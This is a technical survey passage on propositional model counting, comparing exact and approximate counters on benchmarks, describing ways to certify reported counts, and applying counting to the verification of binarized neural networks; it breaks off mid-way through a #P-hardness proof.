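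A counter can hash bit-vectors as numbers instead of hashing their individual bits. SMTApproxMC, from 2016, multiplies the bit-vectors by random coefficients, adds the products and requires the sum to leave a certain remainder. *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* introduced pact, which extends this approach to formulas that also contain real numbers. Pact counts only the bit-vector values, since a condition on real numbers may have infinitely many solutions. If x is an 8-bit number and y is a real number with 3y = x and y > 10, the count is 225, one for each x from 31 to 255.

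Shaw and Meel (2025), in *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains*, compared three kinds of constraint in the counter pact on 3,119 formulas, with ε = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and a one-hour limit. Pact finished 456 formulas with parity constraints on single bits, but only 40 and 33 with two kinds of constraint on whole numbers. An earlier tool that relies on copies of the formula finished 83. Fewer whole-number constraints are needed, because each divides the models into 16 or more parts, but their multiplications are hard for an SMT solver and they need wider numbers for the intermediate results. CryptoMiniSat can process parity constraints directly. On the 64 formulas with a known count, pact's average error with parity constraints was about 3 per cent.

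In theory, pact can also count over integers within fixed limits, but the program does not support this yet.

A formula that contains only bit-vectors can first be translated fully into CNF, which is known as bit-blasting. The tool csb does this. An adder becomes a chain of one-bit adders, and a multiplier for 32-bit numbers adds up 1,024 products of single bits. Each auxiliary variable is defined by an equivalence, so the count stays the same. csb also marks the original input bits for the counter, because they determine all the other variables. Shaw and Meel had to turn off simplifications in the underlying SMT solver that might change the number of models.

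With ApproxMC as its counter, csb finished 640 of 661 formulas, compared with 111 for SMTApproxMC. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* suggested in 2018 that word-level constraints would benefit from elimination methods like those for parity constraints. Until SMT solvers have such methods, translating to bits gives better results.

### What still limits approximate counters

The total number of variables is a poor predictor of a formula's difficulty. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, ApproxMC3 took 113 seconds on a formula with 319,730 variables and 259 seconds on one with 1,914.

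A large independent support is a more serious obstacle. In an expander formula, no variable depends on the others, so the support contains all of them. With 10,000 variables, each parity constraint contains about 5,000 of them. If no vertex of the graph has more than three neighbours, the graph has a set of at least 2,500 vertices with no edges between them, and any subset of these can be false while all other vertices are true. The formula therefore has at least 2²⁵⁰⁰ models, so ApproxMC needs about 2,500 constraints or more, and its elimination step must process some 12 million entries.

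The original formula can also be hard for the solver by itself, and parity constraints make it harder. In each round, the solver must prove at least once that a cell contains no further models, which can take far longer than finding a model.

High precision takes a long time even when every solver call is fast. With the 2016 formula, ε = 0.01 requires a threshold of about 101,000 models. Counting one cell in each of nine rounds, enough for δ = 0.2, would take about 900,000 solver calls, or 25 hours at a tenth of a second per call.

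## Exact and approximate counters compared on the same formulas

Exact counters perform poorly on formulas that do not split into independent parts, while ApproxMC performs poorly on formulas that need many long parity constraints. Which weakness matters more depends on where the formulas come from.

### Six counters on formulas from eleven fields

For *Model Counting in the Wild*, Arijit Shaw and Kuldeep Meel collected 2,262 formulas from 11 fields and ran six counters on them. SharpSAT-TD, D4, GPMC and ExactMC are exact, Ganak is probabilistic exact, and ApproxMC is approximate and was run with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. They used the versions that the counters' developers had entered in the 2023 Model Counting Competition. Each run had one processor core, 16 GB of memory and 3,600 seconds. Meel co-developed ApproxMC, Ganak and ExactMC.

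The table covers every field except neural network verification. "Best exact" is the largest number of formulas that any one of the five exact counters finished, and "any counter" is the number that at least one of the six finished. The last three fields need projected counts, which SharpSAT-TD and ExactMC cannot compute.

| Field | Formulas | Average treewidth | Average independent support | Best exact | ApproxMC | Any counter |
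|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux configuration | 135 | 22 | 799 | 130 | 7 | 130 |
| Industrial configuration | 128 | 18 | 749 | 126 | 4 | 126 |
| Network reliability | 256 | 34 | 942 | 174 | 145 | 177 |
| Information flow | 117 | 67 | 10,268 | 90 | 50 | 106 |
| Robust reachability | 93 | 9 | 1,565 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Bayesian networks | 29 | 16 | 2,411 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Cryptography | 411 | 41 | 293 | 181 | 389 | 389 |
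| Control improvisation | 33 | 35 | 58 | 32 | 32 | 33 |
| Software reliability | 123 | 55 | 1,112 | 79 | 115 | 119 |
| Functional synthesis | 609 | 84 | 682 | 94 | 577 | 577 |

SharpSAT-TD finished 811 of the formulas that need no projection, more than any other counter. That is 75 per cent if there were 1,080 such formulas, as the paper's text states, or 69 per cent if there were 1,169, the sum of the counts for the seven fields. The total of 2,262 is consistent only with 1,080. The order of the counters is the same either way.

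### Why the fields differ

The configuration formulas describe the valid settings of the Linux kernel and of industrial products. Their treewidth is low, so setting a few dozen well-chosen variables splits them into independent parts, and the exact counters finish within seconds. ApproxMC has trouble because most options are free choices, so the independent support contains hundreds of variables and the number of models is usually enormous. The Mercedes formula with 9.9 × 10¹⁰³ models, for example, would need about 340 parity constraints.

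A large support alone does not stop ApproxMC. It finished 91 of the 93 robust reachability formulas, which are used to count the uncontrolled inputs that let a bug occur and have about twice the support of the Linux formulas. A larger support makes each constraint longer, but the number of constraints depends on the logarithm of the model count. The robust reachability formulas probably have far fewer models than the Linux formulas, although the paper does not list the counts.

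The cryptographic formulas come from a program that searches for attacks on encryption. Their average treewidth is 41, and a table with one entry for each setting of 41 variables would have about two trillion entries. But a few hundred variables determine the rest, so the parity constraints stay fairly short. ApproxMC either finished a formula within seconds or did not finish it, and it finished every cryptographic formula that any exact counter did.

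Formulas from functional synthesis, the automatic construction of a function from its specification, combine high treewidth with projection. To avoid counting a setting of the chosen variables twice, an exact counter has to branch on them first, even when a hidden variable would split the formula better. ApproxMC puts only chosen variables in its parity constraints and leaves the hidden ones to the SAT solver. It finished 577 of the 609 formulas, while D4, the best exact counter here, finished 94.

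Projection is not always an obstacle. Every counter that can project finished at least 31 of the 33 formulas for control improvisation, which designs systems that behave randomly within set limits. These formulas have about 58 variables in their support.

Information flow, which measures how much secret data a program leaks, is hard for both exact and approximate counters. Its formulas have high treewidth and the largest supports in the collection. No single counter finished more than 90 formulas, but together the six finished 106, and the fastest counter on each of these took less than 200 seconds. The exact counters therefore differ considerably, even though they all search in a similar way.

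### How well treewidth and support predict running time

Shaw and Meel also calculated the correlation between each counter's running time and two properties of the formulas. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

| Counter | Treewidth | Independent support |
|---|---|---|
| SharpSAT-TD | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| GPMC | 0.47 | −0.09 |
| ExactMC | 0.42 | −0.18 |
| D4 | 0.41 | −0.20 |
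| Ganak | 0.38 | −0.22 |
| ApproxMC | −0.03 | 0.27 |

The signs of the correlations fit the mechanisms, but the relationships are weak. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that a linear relationship explains, is 23 per cent for SharpSAT-TD and treewidth and 7 per cent for ApproxMC and support. ApproxMC took around 1,000 seconds on some formulas of treewidth 10 but less than 100 seconds on most of those with treewidth between 50 and 60. It also finished many formulas with more than 1,000 support variables in under 10 seconds.

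Part of the weakness may come from measurement, because Shaw and Meel used FlowCutter and Arjun, which give only upper bounds on the treewidth and the size of the smallest support. Fichte and Hecher had the same difficulty with the competition formulas. In the ordinary counting track in 2023, the median treewidth bound was 172 for the formulas that no counter solved and 67 for most of the others. Fichte and Hecher did not treat this difference as a correlation, because a poor decomposition can make the bound much higher than the true treewidth.

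### The Model Counting Competition

The Model Counting Competition started in 2020 and runs every year. From 2021 to 2023 each track used 200 formulas. The organisers published 100 of them in advance for testing and ranked the counters on the other 100. Each run was limited to 3,600 seconds and 32 GB of memory.

The table gives the number of ranked formulas that the best entry solved. The approximate entries combined several programs or used an approximate setting. The formulas changed every year, so the columns are not comparable.

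| Track | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best exact entry | SharpSAT-TD, 78 | SharpSAT-TD with Arjun, 79 | SharpSAT-TD, 82 |
| Ordinary, best approximate entry | 61 | 74 | 79 |
| Weighted | SharpSAT-TD, 90 | SharpSAT-TD, 75 | SharpSAT-TD, 75 |
| Projected, best exact entry | GPMC, 70 | GPMC, 72 | D4, 71 |
| Projected, best approximate entry | 52 | 83 | 81 |
| Projected and weighted | – | GPMC, 79 | GPMC, 82 |

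Exact counters led on ordinary counting in all three years, and approximate entries led on projected counting in 2022 and 2023. The 2021 result for projected counting depended on the scoring rule, which required every answer to be within 1 per cent of the true count. Narasimha, an entry that combined ApproxMC with exact counters, gave 74 answers within a factor of 1.8, but 22 missed the 1 per cent margin. It came third with 52, and GPMC won with 70. The organisers began ranking exact and approximate counters separately in 2022.

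The choice of formulas also affected the results. In 2021 the organisers sorted the candidates by how long five exact counters took on them, and Fichte and Hecher acknowledge that this may have favoured existing techniques. In 2022 and 2023 the organisers discarded formulas that sharpSAT could solve within 60 seconds, then sampled from each source to get 160 formulas with a known count and 40 without. This removed many of the formulas that exact counters solve fastest, but kept most of the track within reach of existing programs.

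Few people submitted weighted or projected formulas, so the organisers made most of them from ordinary ones by choosing the weights or projection variables at random. In real applications, the projection variables usually have a meaning, such as the inputs of a program, and often determine many of the others. Randomly chosen variables lack this structure, so the projected track may be a poor guide to how counters perform on program analysis or synthesis.

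Five formulas in the 2023 ordinary track had a median count of about 10³⁹⁰⁸⁸, for which ApproxMC would need roughly 130,000 parity constraints. Fichte and Hecher suspect that the size of the formulas and the strict accuracy rules explain why approximate counters did not beat exact ones in this track.

### Results since 2023

Ganak won every track of the Model Counting Competition in 2024 and again in 2025, the year of the sixth competition according to *MC 2025* (2025). By then its developers had redesigned it to switch to a SAT solver earlier. The 2023 version in the 2024 comparison was much weaker. It finished none of the 29 Bayesian networks, while four of the other five counters finished all 29 and GPMC finished 28. This suggests a fault in the program or its settings rather than a limit of the method.

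At a February 2026 meeting summarised by Marquis and colleagues, Alexis de Colnet reported that counters that recognise symmetry had also entered the latest competition. Like d4-dyn, they recognise components that differ only in variable names. The organisers concluded that exact methods had improved enough to often outperform approximate ones, but that approximate counters still do well on projected formulas and give rough estimates for large ones.

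Approximate counting still has a large advantage on some ordinary counts. In Shaw and Meel's 2026 test of csb on 661 bit-vector formulas, the approximate mode finished 640 and the exact mode finished 418. The approximate mode's parity constraints need only the input bits, while the circuits for arithmetic tend to have high treewidth.

### XCount, a counter for one kind of problem

A counter built for one type of problem can beat both exact and approximate general counters. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents one called XCount for decision tree ensembles. A decision tree puts an input through a series of comparisons, such as whether a person's age is below 40, and outputs a number. An ensemble adds the numbers from many trees.

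XCount measures how sensitive the ensemble is to a chosen feature, such as age. The thresholds in the trees divide the possible inputs into finitely many regions, each with a constant output. A region is sensitive if a small change in the chosen feature alone leads to a region whose output differs by more than a set gap. In one example, two features with two thresholds each give 3 × 3 = 9 regions. Two adjacent regions have outputs of −15 and 70, a difference of 85, so only these two are sensitive for a gap of 80.

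XCount counts the sensitive regions as follows.

1. List all pairs of settings of the chosen feature that are close enough to compare.
2. For each pair, fix the feature in every tree, which removes many branches. Then build a decision diagram of the settings of the other features for which the two outputs differ by more than the gap.
3. Go through the diagrams while keeping a random sample of the sensitive regions found so far, in which each region appears p times on average. At first p = 1.
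4. At each new diagram, delete the regions it covers from the sample and draw new ones from the diagram at the current rate p. If the sample would become too large, drop each region with probability 1/2 and halve p.
5. At the end, divide the size of the sample by p.

The deletion in step 4 prevents double counting, because a region that belongs to several diagrams stays in the sample only if it is sampled from the last of them. Pepin, the DNF counter for streams, handles overlapping cubes the same way. For ε = δ = 0.1, the sample holds at most about 6,600 regions, and the result is within 10 per cent of the true count with probability at least 0.9.

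Naik and colleagues trained ensembles of 10 to 100 trees on ten data sets and created 3,194 counting problems, with limits of 1,800 seconds and 4 GB of memory per problem. They translated the same problems into CNF for Ganak and ApproxMC. XCount finished 1,552 problems, Ganak 721 and ApproxMC 579. A method that builds one exact decision diagram for the whole ensemble finished 153. Where Ganak provided the exact count, 99 per cent of XCount's answers were within 10 per cent of it.

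Most of the gain comes from the decision diagrams and the division into pairs, and sampling adds less. On 509 problems from one data set, XCount finished 345, and a version that merged the diagrams exactly finished 289. When Naik and colleagues gave the separate pairs to Ganak as CNF formulas, it finished only 33. Adding up the outputs of many trees takes a lot of arithmetic, which becomes a large and complicated CNF formula, while a decision diagram can store the sums directly. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the three programs would compare on other formulas, and XCount does not accept CNF.

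XCount also finished fewer than half of its own problems with more than 400 thresholds, and the largest ensemble had 4,597. XCount counts regions rather than measuring the share of inputs, so a region containing one person in a million counts as much as one containing half the population.

### What the comparisons leave out

When a formula is listed as "solved", an exact counter has found its true count, but ApproxMC has only estimated it. The difference is small for some uses but large for others, such as finding the share of cars with a given option, which is a ratio of two counts. If both counts are estimates, the share can be off by a factor of 1.8² = 3.24, and the guaranteed confidence falls to 0.6. A compiler such as D4 can also produce a circuit that answers further questions without a new search, an advantage that a table of solved formulas doesn't show.

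Results at one value of ε can't be carried over to another. With the 2016 formula, ApproxMC's threshold is about 18 times as high at ε = 0.1, the setting in the XCount tests, as at ε = 0.8. *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic* (2026) ran ApproxMC against Ganak at ε = 0.05, where the threshold is about 62 times as high as at ε = 0.8. With 18 times the work, a counter that takes five seconds on a cryptographic formula at ε = 0.8 could still finish well within an hour, but one that takes 40 minutes would time out.

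In early trials for the 2024 comparison, a longer time limit let the counters finish only a few more formulas. The limit has more effect on how the counters rank. SharpSAT-TD spends about 600 seconds on a tree decomposition before it starts to count, so it would solve almost no formulas with a ten-minute limit, although it finished more ordinary counts than any other counter with a one-hour limit.

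The mix of formulas can also change the ranking. Cryptography accounts for 411 of the 1,169 ordinary counts in the 2024 comparison. Without it, D4 would finish the most counts, 639 of 758, followed by ExactMC with 632 and SharpSAT-TD with 630, while ApproxMC would finish 326. If each of the seven fields had equal weight, SharpSAT-TD would finish 82 per cent on average and ApproxMC 57 per cent, compared with 69 and 61 per cent in the raw totals.

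The way a problem is encoded can also favour one method. The network reliability problems started as weighted counts, and their creators made them ordinary counts by replacing each weight with a small formula over new variables. A probability of 3/8, for example, becomes a formula that is true for three of the eight settings of three new variables. An exact counter such as SharpSAT-TD can read the weights directly, so it would not need the extra variables.

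### The case for portfolios

A portfolio runs several counters on the same formula and returns the first answer. The virtual best solver, a hypothetical program that picks the fastest counter for each formula, shows the most a portfolio could achieve. In the 2024 comparison, the virtual best solver finished 2,106 formulas, including those from neural network verification. ApproxMC finished 1,756, more than any other counter.

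Running all six counters at once reaches the same total, but it takes six cores and up to 96 GB of memory. Outside neural network verification, 1,777 formulas were finished by at least one counter. A simpler rule, using ApproxMC for cryptography and the three projected fields and D4 for everything else, would have finished 1,752 of them. Sixteen of the 25 missing formulas are from information flow, where the choice of exact counter matters most. This rule was chosen with the results already known, but people usually know which field their formulas come from, and the field predicts success better than treewidth or support does.

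A counter can be useful in a portfolio even if it is rarely the fastest. D4 was the fastest on only 67 formulas, compared with 1,114 for ApproxMC, but it is the better partner for ApproxMC in the rule above because it finishes many formulas that ApproxMC cannot. SharpSAT-TD was never the fastest, because of its long preparation.

A portfolio running on one core has to divide the time between its counters, so adding a second counter helps only if it solves enough formulas that the first one misses. In the 2023 competition, the same team entered Ganak and Arjun both with and without ApproxMC. Adding ApproxMC raised the number of solved formulas from 71 to 79 on ordinary counting and from 64 to 81 on projected counting. In 2022, however, SharpSAT-TD with Arjun solved 79 ordinary formulas, while an approximate version of the same combination solved 74.

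A portfolio also needs to report which counter produced the answer. One that tries an exact counter for half an hour before switching to ApproxMC may return either the true count or an estimate within a factor of 1.8. The PAC guarantee covers both cases, because an exact answer always lies within the tolerance and the switch does not depend on ApproxMC's random choices. But a user who mistakes the estimate for an exact count may draw conclusions from meaningless digits.

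## How a reported count can be checked

A satisfying assignment can be checked by going through the clauses once, but a count is much harder to check. If a counter reports 21 models for the chain formula, a list of 21 satisfying assignments shows only that there are at least 21. Ruling out a 22nd takes a proof that the formula has no models outside the list. The list and the proof together certify the count, but they can be enormous. Capelli (2019), in *Knowledge compilation languages as proof systems*, notes that a formula with n variables and no clauses has 2ⁿ models to list. No known kind of certificate has polynomial size for every formula. Goenka and Jhanwar (2026), in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*, point out that one would imply NP = coNP, meaning that every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it has no models.

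Published counts have been wrong before. Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, mention a 1996 count of the closed knight's tours of a chessboard, which Brendan McKay corrected a year later. An error matters more when the count is used as evidence of safety. If a counter misses some of the inputs on which a neural network breaks a rule, the network looks safer than it is, and the mistake can't be detected from the number alone.

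### Why a circuit is not enough

A Decision-DNNF lets anyone recompute the count in one pass. The result is correct only if the circuit and the formula have exactly the same models.

A checker can easily verify that every model of the circuit satisfies the formula by taking one clause at a time and working up from the literals. A literal guarantees the clause if the clause contains it, an "and" gate if at least one input guarantees it, and an "or" gate if both inputs do. For the clause (x3 or x4) in the chain, one branch of the root contains x3 and the other contains x4, so the root guarantees the clause.

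The difficult part is checking that the circuit includes every model of the formula. Capelli showed that this check is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as proving that a formula has no models. For the circuit "false", the two problems are the same, because that circuit is correct exactly when the formula has no models.

If a faulty counter loses the branch of the chain in which x3 is false, the remaining circuit has 15 models. All of them satisfy the formula, so the circuit passes the easy check. That check therefore catches counts that are too high but misses counts that are too low, which are the dangerous ones when counting a network's failures.

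### Adding evidence to the circuit

Capelli's proof system, kcps, labels every dead end of the circuit with a clause that the assignment violates there. In the chain, the search reaches a dead end if it sets x3 and x2 to false, and the label is (x2 or x3). The checker confirms that every path from the root to this point makes both literals false. The faulty circuit fails this test because it stops as soon as x3 is false, and no clause of the chain consists of x3 alone.

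Counters also abandon a branch when a SAT solver proves that it contains no models, even if no original clause is violated yet. CD4, a modified version of D4, therefore outputs the solver's learned clauses, and a separate program checks them. Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025) found in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* that a faulty compiler could fool this check. The program accepted any new clause that kept the formula satisfiable, even if the clause removed models. For example, (x1 or x3) has 6 models over three variables, and the program allowed the compiler to add (x2 or not x3), which leaves only 4. Accepting only clauses that follow from the formula fixes the flaw.

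Bryant and colleagues designed their own format, CPOG, so that it doesn't depend on how the counter searched. Each gate gets a variable, defined by a few clauses, as in the Tseitin transformation. The certificate then derives new clauses, ending with one stating that the root is true. To check a derived clause, the checker assumes it is false and sets the values this forces until it reaches a contradiction.

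Four derived clauses are enough for the chain, one for each "or" gate:

1. Q is "x5 or (not x5 and x6)". If Q were false, x5 would be false, and the clause (x5 or x6) would force x6 to be true. That would make Q true, a contradiction, so Q is true in every model of the formula.
2. P is true by the same argument, with the clause (x1 or x2).
3. R is "(x4 and Q) or (not x4 and x5)". If R were false, x4 would be false because Q is true. The clause (x4 or x5) would then force x5 to be true, which makes R true.
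4. If the root were false, x3 would be false because P and R are true. Two clauses would then force x2 and x4 to be true, which makes the branch "not x3 and x2 and x4 and Q" true.

The faulty circuit has no such branch, so the last step doesn't produce a contradiction and the checker rejects the certificate.

A CPOG certificate must also prove that no two inputs of an "or" gate can be true at once. While formally verifying the system, Bryant and colleagues discovered that this proof must use only the definitions of the gates, because the checker would accept some wrong results if the proof could also use the formula's clauses.

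### MICE and the running time of counters

MICE derives a count line by line instead of annotating a circuit. *On Proof Systems for #QBF* (2026) expands the name as "Model-counting Induction by Claim Extension". Each line, called a claim, consists of a set of clauses, values for some of the variables, and the number of models that agree with those values.

The join rule multiplies the counts of two claims if both fix every variable that their clauses share. In the chain, the clauses (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3) share only x3 with the other three clauses. One join therefore multiplies the counts for x3 true (3 × 5 = 15), and a second multiplies the counts for x3 false (2 × 3 = 6). Another rule adds the two results to give 21.

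MICE cannot reuse a count when different assignments leave the same clauses. If a is false, the clause (a or x or y) becomes (x or y), and so does (b or x or y) if b is false. A counter with a cache counts (x or y) once, but MICE has to derive the count separately in each case. In the paper that also analysed cache lookups, Beyersdorff and colleagues proved that this can make proofs exponentially longer. They used pebbling formulas, which encode a game on a graph and are standard in the study of proof length. These formulas have proofs of size O(n) in a system the paper introduced, while every MICE proof has size 2^Ω(n). One additional rule, which transfers a count between claims that leave the same clauses, makes MICE as strong as the new system.

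A proof in the new system is a Decision-DNNF in which every gate corresponds to the formula that remains at that point of the search, with a Resolution proof at each dead end. For every formula, the size of the shortest such proof matches the running time of a caching counter that makes ideal choices, up to a polynomial. A counter can therefore produce a certificate with at most polynomial extra work. If a formula has no short proof, every counter of this kind is slow on it, whatever variables it branches on.

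CPOG is a stronger proof system than kcps and MICE. Any proof in those systems can be converted into a CPOG proof with at most a polynomial increase in size, and for some formulas CPOG proofs are exponentially shorter. Every kcps or MICE proof contains a Decision-DNNF or can be converted into one, so every kcps or MICE certificate for the expander formulas is exponentially large.

### What exact certificates cost

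Bryant and colleagues tested CPOG on 180 formulas from the 2022 Model Counting Competition. D4 compiled 123 of them within 4,000 seconds, and Bryant and colleagues fully verified 111 of these results. For seven more formulas, they could only establish that the circuit contained no false models, which makes its count a lower bound. Producing and checking the certificate took a median of 12.5 times as long as compiling the formula with D4, and some certificate files were larger than 150 GB.

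CD4's tools were a median of 7.8 times as fast as CPOG's on formulas that both finished, but they can't check results when D4 simplifies the formula first. MICE's tools were a median of 7.7 times slower than CPOG's, and they did especially badly on circuits with many shared parts. Only CPOG has a formally verified checker, which took a median of 3.5 times as long as the developers' unverified one.

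The verified checker was worth the extra time. Bryant and colleagues never saw D4 produce a wrong result in thousands of runs, but Fichte and Szeider found that the unverified checker reported a wrong count on 7 of 91 certificates. In one case it gave 8,281,581,627,129,036,755 instead of 8,281,581,627,129,350,099. The certificates were valid, and the error came from the checker's arithmetic. The verified checker reported the correct count for all 91. It relied on two unproved lemmas, but Fichte and Szeider showed how to avoid relying on them.

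Their own tool, count-catcher, turns a CPOG certificate into a theorem in Lean, and did so for 96 of the 180 formulas. The median times were 3.5 seconds for D4, 30.3 seconds to generate the certificate and 15.7 seconds for Lean. Certificate generation is also the main limit, failing on 26 of the 123 formulas that D4 finished. The user still has to trust Lean's compiler and runtime as well as its logical core.

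A certified count is correct for the formula, but the formula may not describe the intended problem. Count-catcher also lets a user prove that the formula's models correspond one to one to the objects of interest. Fichte and Szeider did this for Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids in which every row and column contains each of eight symbols once. Their proof that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 of them required 737 certificates, 7.9 terabytes of data and 90 hours of checking. A fully certified count of a network's failures would need a similar proof that the formula describes the network.

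Many counters, including Ganak, output a count without a certificate. For projected counts, an extension of CPOG certifies that the circuit matches the formula on the chosen variables, but its verified checker does not certify the number computed from the circuit.

Interactive proofs avoid large certificates. In the sum-check protocol, a prover answers a series of random questions about a polynomial built from the formula, and a verifier with little computing power catches a false count with high probability. The standard prover needs about 2ⁿ steps. Goenka and Jhanwar used the algorithms that refuted ETH to reduce this to 2^O(n/√log n) for 3-CNF formulas with O(n) clauses, but the improvement has no practical benefit at realistic sizes.

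### Checking an approximate count

A check of a single ApproxMC run can show that the program followed the algorithm for a given set of random bits. If the bits are fair, the guarantee then follows from the theorem about the algorithm. No check of a single run can show that the answer is within the tolerance, because that would require the true count.

Tan and colleagues built a system that works this way. They proved once and for all in Isabelle that ApproxMC satisfies its PAC guarantee and that their certificate checker, CertCheck, accepts a count outside the tolerance with probability at most δ. The bound on CertCheck holds for any program that produces the certificate, even one that is faulty or malicious and has access to the random bits in advance.

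CertCheck uses the random bits to rebuild the parity constraints. For ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, there are nine rounds. The certificate gives the number of constraints m at which each round stopped, and CertCheck verifies three things:

- At least 73 different models satisfy the formula and the first m − 1 constraints, so the search could not have stopped earlier.
- Each model listed for the final cell satisfies the formula and the first m constraints, and there are fewer than 73 of them.
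- The final cell contains no other models. A separate program checks a proof of this.

Adding constraints can only shrink a cell, so these checks determine m. CertCheck can skip the other cells the counter examined, and a run needs only nine proofs that no models remain.

Those proofs mix clauses with parity constraints. Older proof formats had to express parity reasoning in other terms, which made the proofs very long. Tan and colleagues added parity steps to an existing format and built a verified checker for it. The new proofs were on average 30 times smaller than those of an earlier method.

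The tests used 1,896 formulas and limited each program to 5,000 seconds and 16 GB of memory. ApproxMC finished 1,211 formulas, and a version that also wrote certificates finished 1,202. CertCheck verified 1,018 of these certificates, or 84.7 per cent, and took on average 4.6 times as long as the counter. It ran out of memory on 138 and out of time on 46. It verified only 623 when it used the best of the older methods for checking the proofs.

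Users must still trust Isabelle, the code that connects the programs, and the source of the random bits. The source matters because, when δ = 0.2, the guarantee allows up to a fifth of random choices to give a wrong answer. Someone who controls the bits could try several sets and keep one that gives a convenient count. A user relying on another party's count can prevent this by supplying the bits or taking them from a source that neither side controls.

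The certificate also does not cover preprocessing. In the same tests, ApproxMC finished 1,787 formulas when it used an independent support and ApproxMC6's rounding method, neither of which Tan and colleagues had certified. If a preprocessor wrongly reports that a set of variables determines all the others, ApproxMC counts only the settings of that set, and CertCheck could accept an estimate far too low for the original formula.

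## Verifying neural networks by counting inputs

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network gets most of the training examples right. The network can still make errors on other inputs, so people who rely on it want to know how common those errors are.

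### Why a yes or no is not enough

Most verification tools decide whether any input in a given region breaks a property. For trained networks, the answer is usually yes. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used 960 formulas about whether small changes to an image can alter a network's answer, and 835 of them have at least one failing image. *Precise quantitative analysis of binarized neural networks* likewise argues that in many applications a failing input almost surely exists, so confirming that there is one provides little information.

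Counting misclassified inputs can distinguish between networks that all fail on some input. Downing, Eiers and colleagues, in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, compared two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 voice measurements. For one patient, they let two of the measurements take 33 values each, giving 1,089 possible inputs. Network A misclassified 12 of them and network B 273.

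Over 11 such regions the order was reversed, and Network B did better. Network A kept the correct answer on an average of 90.4 per cent of the inputs, with 42.7 per cent in its worst region. Network B averaged 95.4 per cent, with 74.9 per cent in its worst region.

### Three properties as counts

In 2019 Teodora Baluta and four colleagues presented NPAQ, the first system to count such inputs with a PAC guarantee, in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*. NPAQ writes the network and the property as one formula and counts its models, projected onto the network's input bits. Baluta and colleagues applied it to three properties:

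- Robustness: take an image from the test set and count the images that differ from it in a few pixels and get a different label.
- Success of a planted trigger: an attacker can train a network to give a chosen label to any image that contains a certain pattern. To measure the success rate, fix the pixels of the pattern, leave the rest free, and count the images that get the attacker's label.
- Fairness: run two copies of the network on the same person, changing only one protected attribute, such as gender. Count the people for whom the two predictions agree, those for whom the change raises the prediction, and those for whom it lowers it.

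Dividing the count by the number of possible inputs gives the probability of the event for an input chosen uniformly at random. Real inputs are not uniformly distributed, which affects how to read some of the results below.

### From a neuron to clauses

NPAQ handles binarized neural networks, in which every weight is −1 or +1 and every neuron outputs −1 or +1 depending on the sign of its weighted sum. These networks need little memory and run quickly on small devices. They also suit model counters because every value passed between layers is a single bit.

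Suppose a neuron has three inputs, weights +1, +1 and −1, and a bias of 0, and fires if its sum is at least 0. Each input is either true (+1) or false (−1), so each of the literals x1, x2 and "not x3" adds 1 to the sum when it is true and subtracts 1 when it is false. If k of the three literals are true, the sum is k − (3 − k) = 2k − 3, which is at least 0 when k is 2 or 3. The neuron therefore fires when at least two of the literals are true, which happens on 4 of the 8 inputs, namely 110, 111, 100 and 010 (with 1 for true and 0 for false).

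Every neuron in the hidden layers reduces in this way to a cardinality constraint, a condition that at least k of n literals are true. Trained networks also contain real-valued biases and a rescaling step called batch normalization, but these only move the threshold. Baluta and colleagues give an example neuron with three weights of +1 whose sum must be at least −0.87. The condition 2a − 3 ≥ −0.87 means a ≥ 1.065, which is the same as a ≥ 2 because a is a whole number.

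Let y stand for "the neuron fires". Six clauses define y for the first neuron:

(not y or x1 or x2) and (not y or x1 or not x3) and (not y or x2 or not x3)

(y or not x1 or not x2) and (y or not x1 or x3) and (y or not x2 or x3)

If y is true, the first three clauses prevent any two of the literals from being false together. If y is false, the other three prevent any two from being true together. This direct method is infeasible for larger neurons because it lists every combination. With 100 inputs and k = 50, it needs about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses.

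NPAQ instead encodes a circuit that sorts the literals. The circuit consists of comparators, each of which takes two bits and outputs their "or" followed by their "and", so that true bits move to the front. After sorting, the bit in position k is true exactly when at least k literals are true. For the small neuron, the part of the circuit that matters is:

- p = x1 or x2
- q = x1 and x2
- r = q or not x3
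- y = p and r

Each definition takes three clauses, for a total of 12 instead of 6, but the number grows slowly with the size of the neuron. Kenneth Batcher's sorting network sorts 100 literals with at most 1,471 comparators, or fewer than 9,000 clauses.

### Keeping the count intact

As with the reliability formula, defining the auxiliary variables in only one direction saves clauses but can add models. For the small neuron, this encoding has 5 models with y true instead of 4. Projecting onto x1, x2 and x3 restores the correct count.

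Projection cannot correct every shortcut. Suppose a neuron in the next layer fires exactly when y is false. The one-way definitions allow y to be false on any input, even where the first neuron fires. The second neuron therefore appears to fire on all 8 inputs, and the projected count is 8 instead of 4. A neuron whose output feeds into another layer needs a definition that fixes its value in both directions.

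Baluta and colleagues call an encoding that preserves the count "equicardinal" and give two conditions for it. Every model of the original constraint must extend to a model of the clauses, and every model of the clauses, restricted to the original variables, must satisfy the original constraint. The next-layer example violates the second condition.

They also proved that encodings with this property can be joined if they share only original variables. NPAQ can therefore encode a network one neuron at a time and the projected count for the whole formula is still correct, so the only error comes from the approximate counter.

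The numbers of variables and clauses grow in proportion to the network's size. NPAQ encoded each network in at most a minute, and the largest formulas it handled had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses.

### Why counting a network's inputs is #P-hard

Binarized networks can also represent CNF formulas. Baluta and colleagues used this to prove that counting the inputs for which a network satisfies a given property is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P.

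1. Give the network one input for each literal in each clause.
2. Add a neuron for each clause that fires when at least one of the clause's literals is true. The weight is −1 for a negated variable and +1 otherwise.
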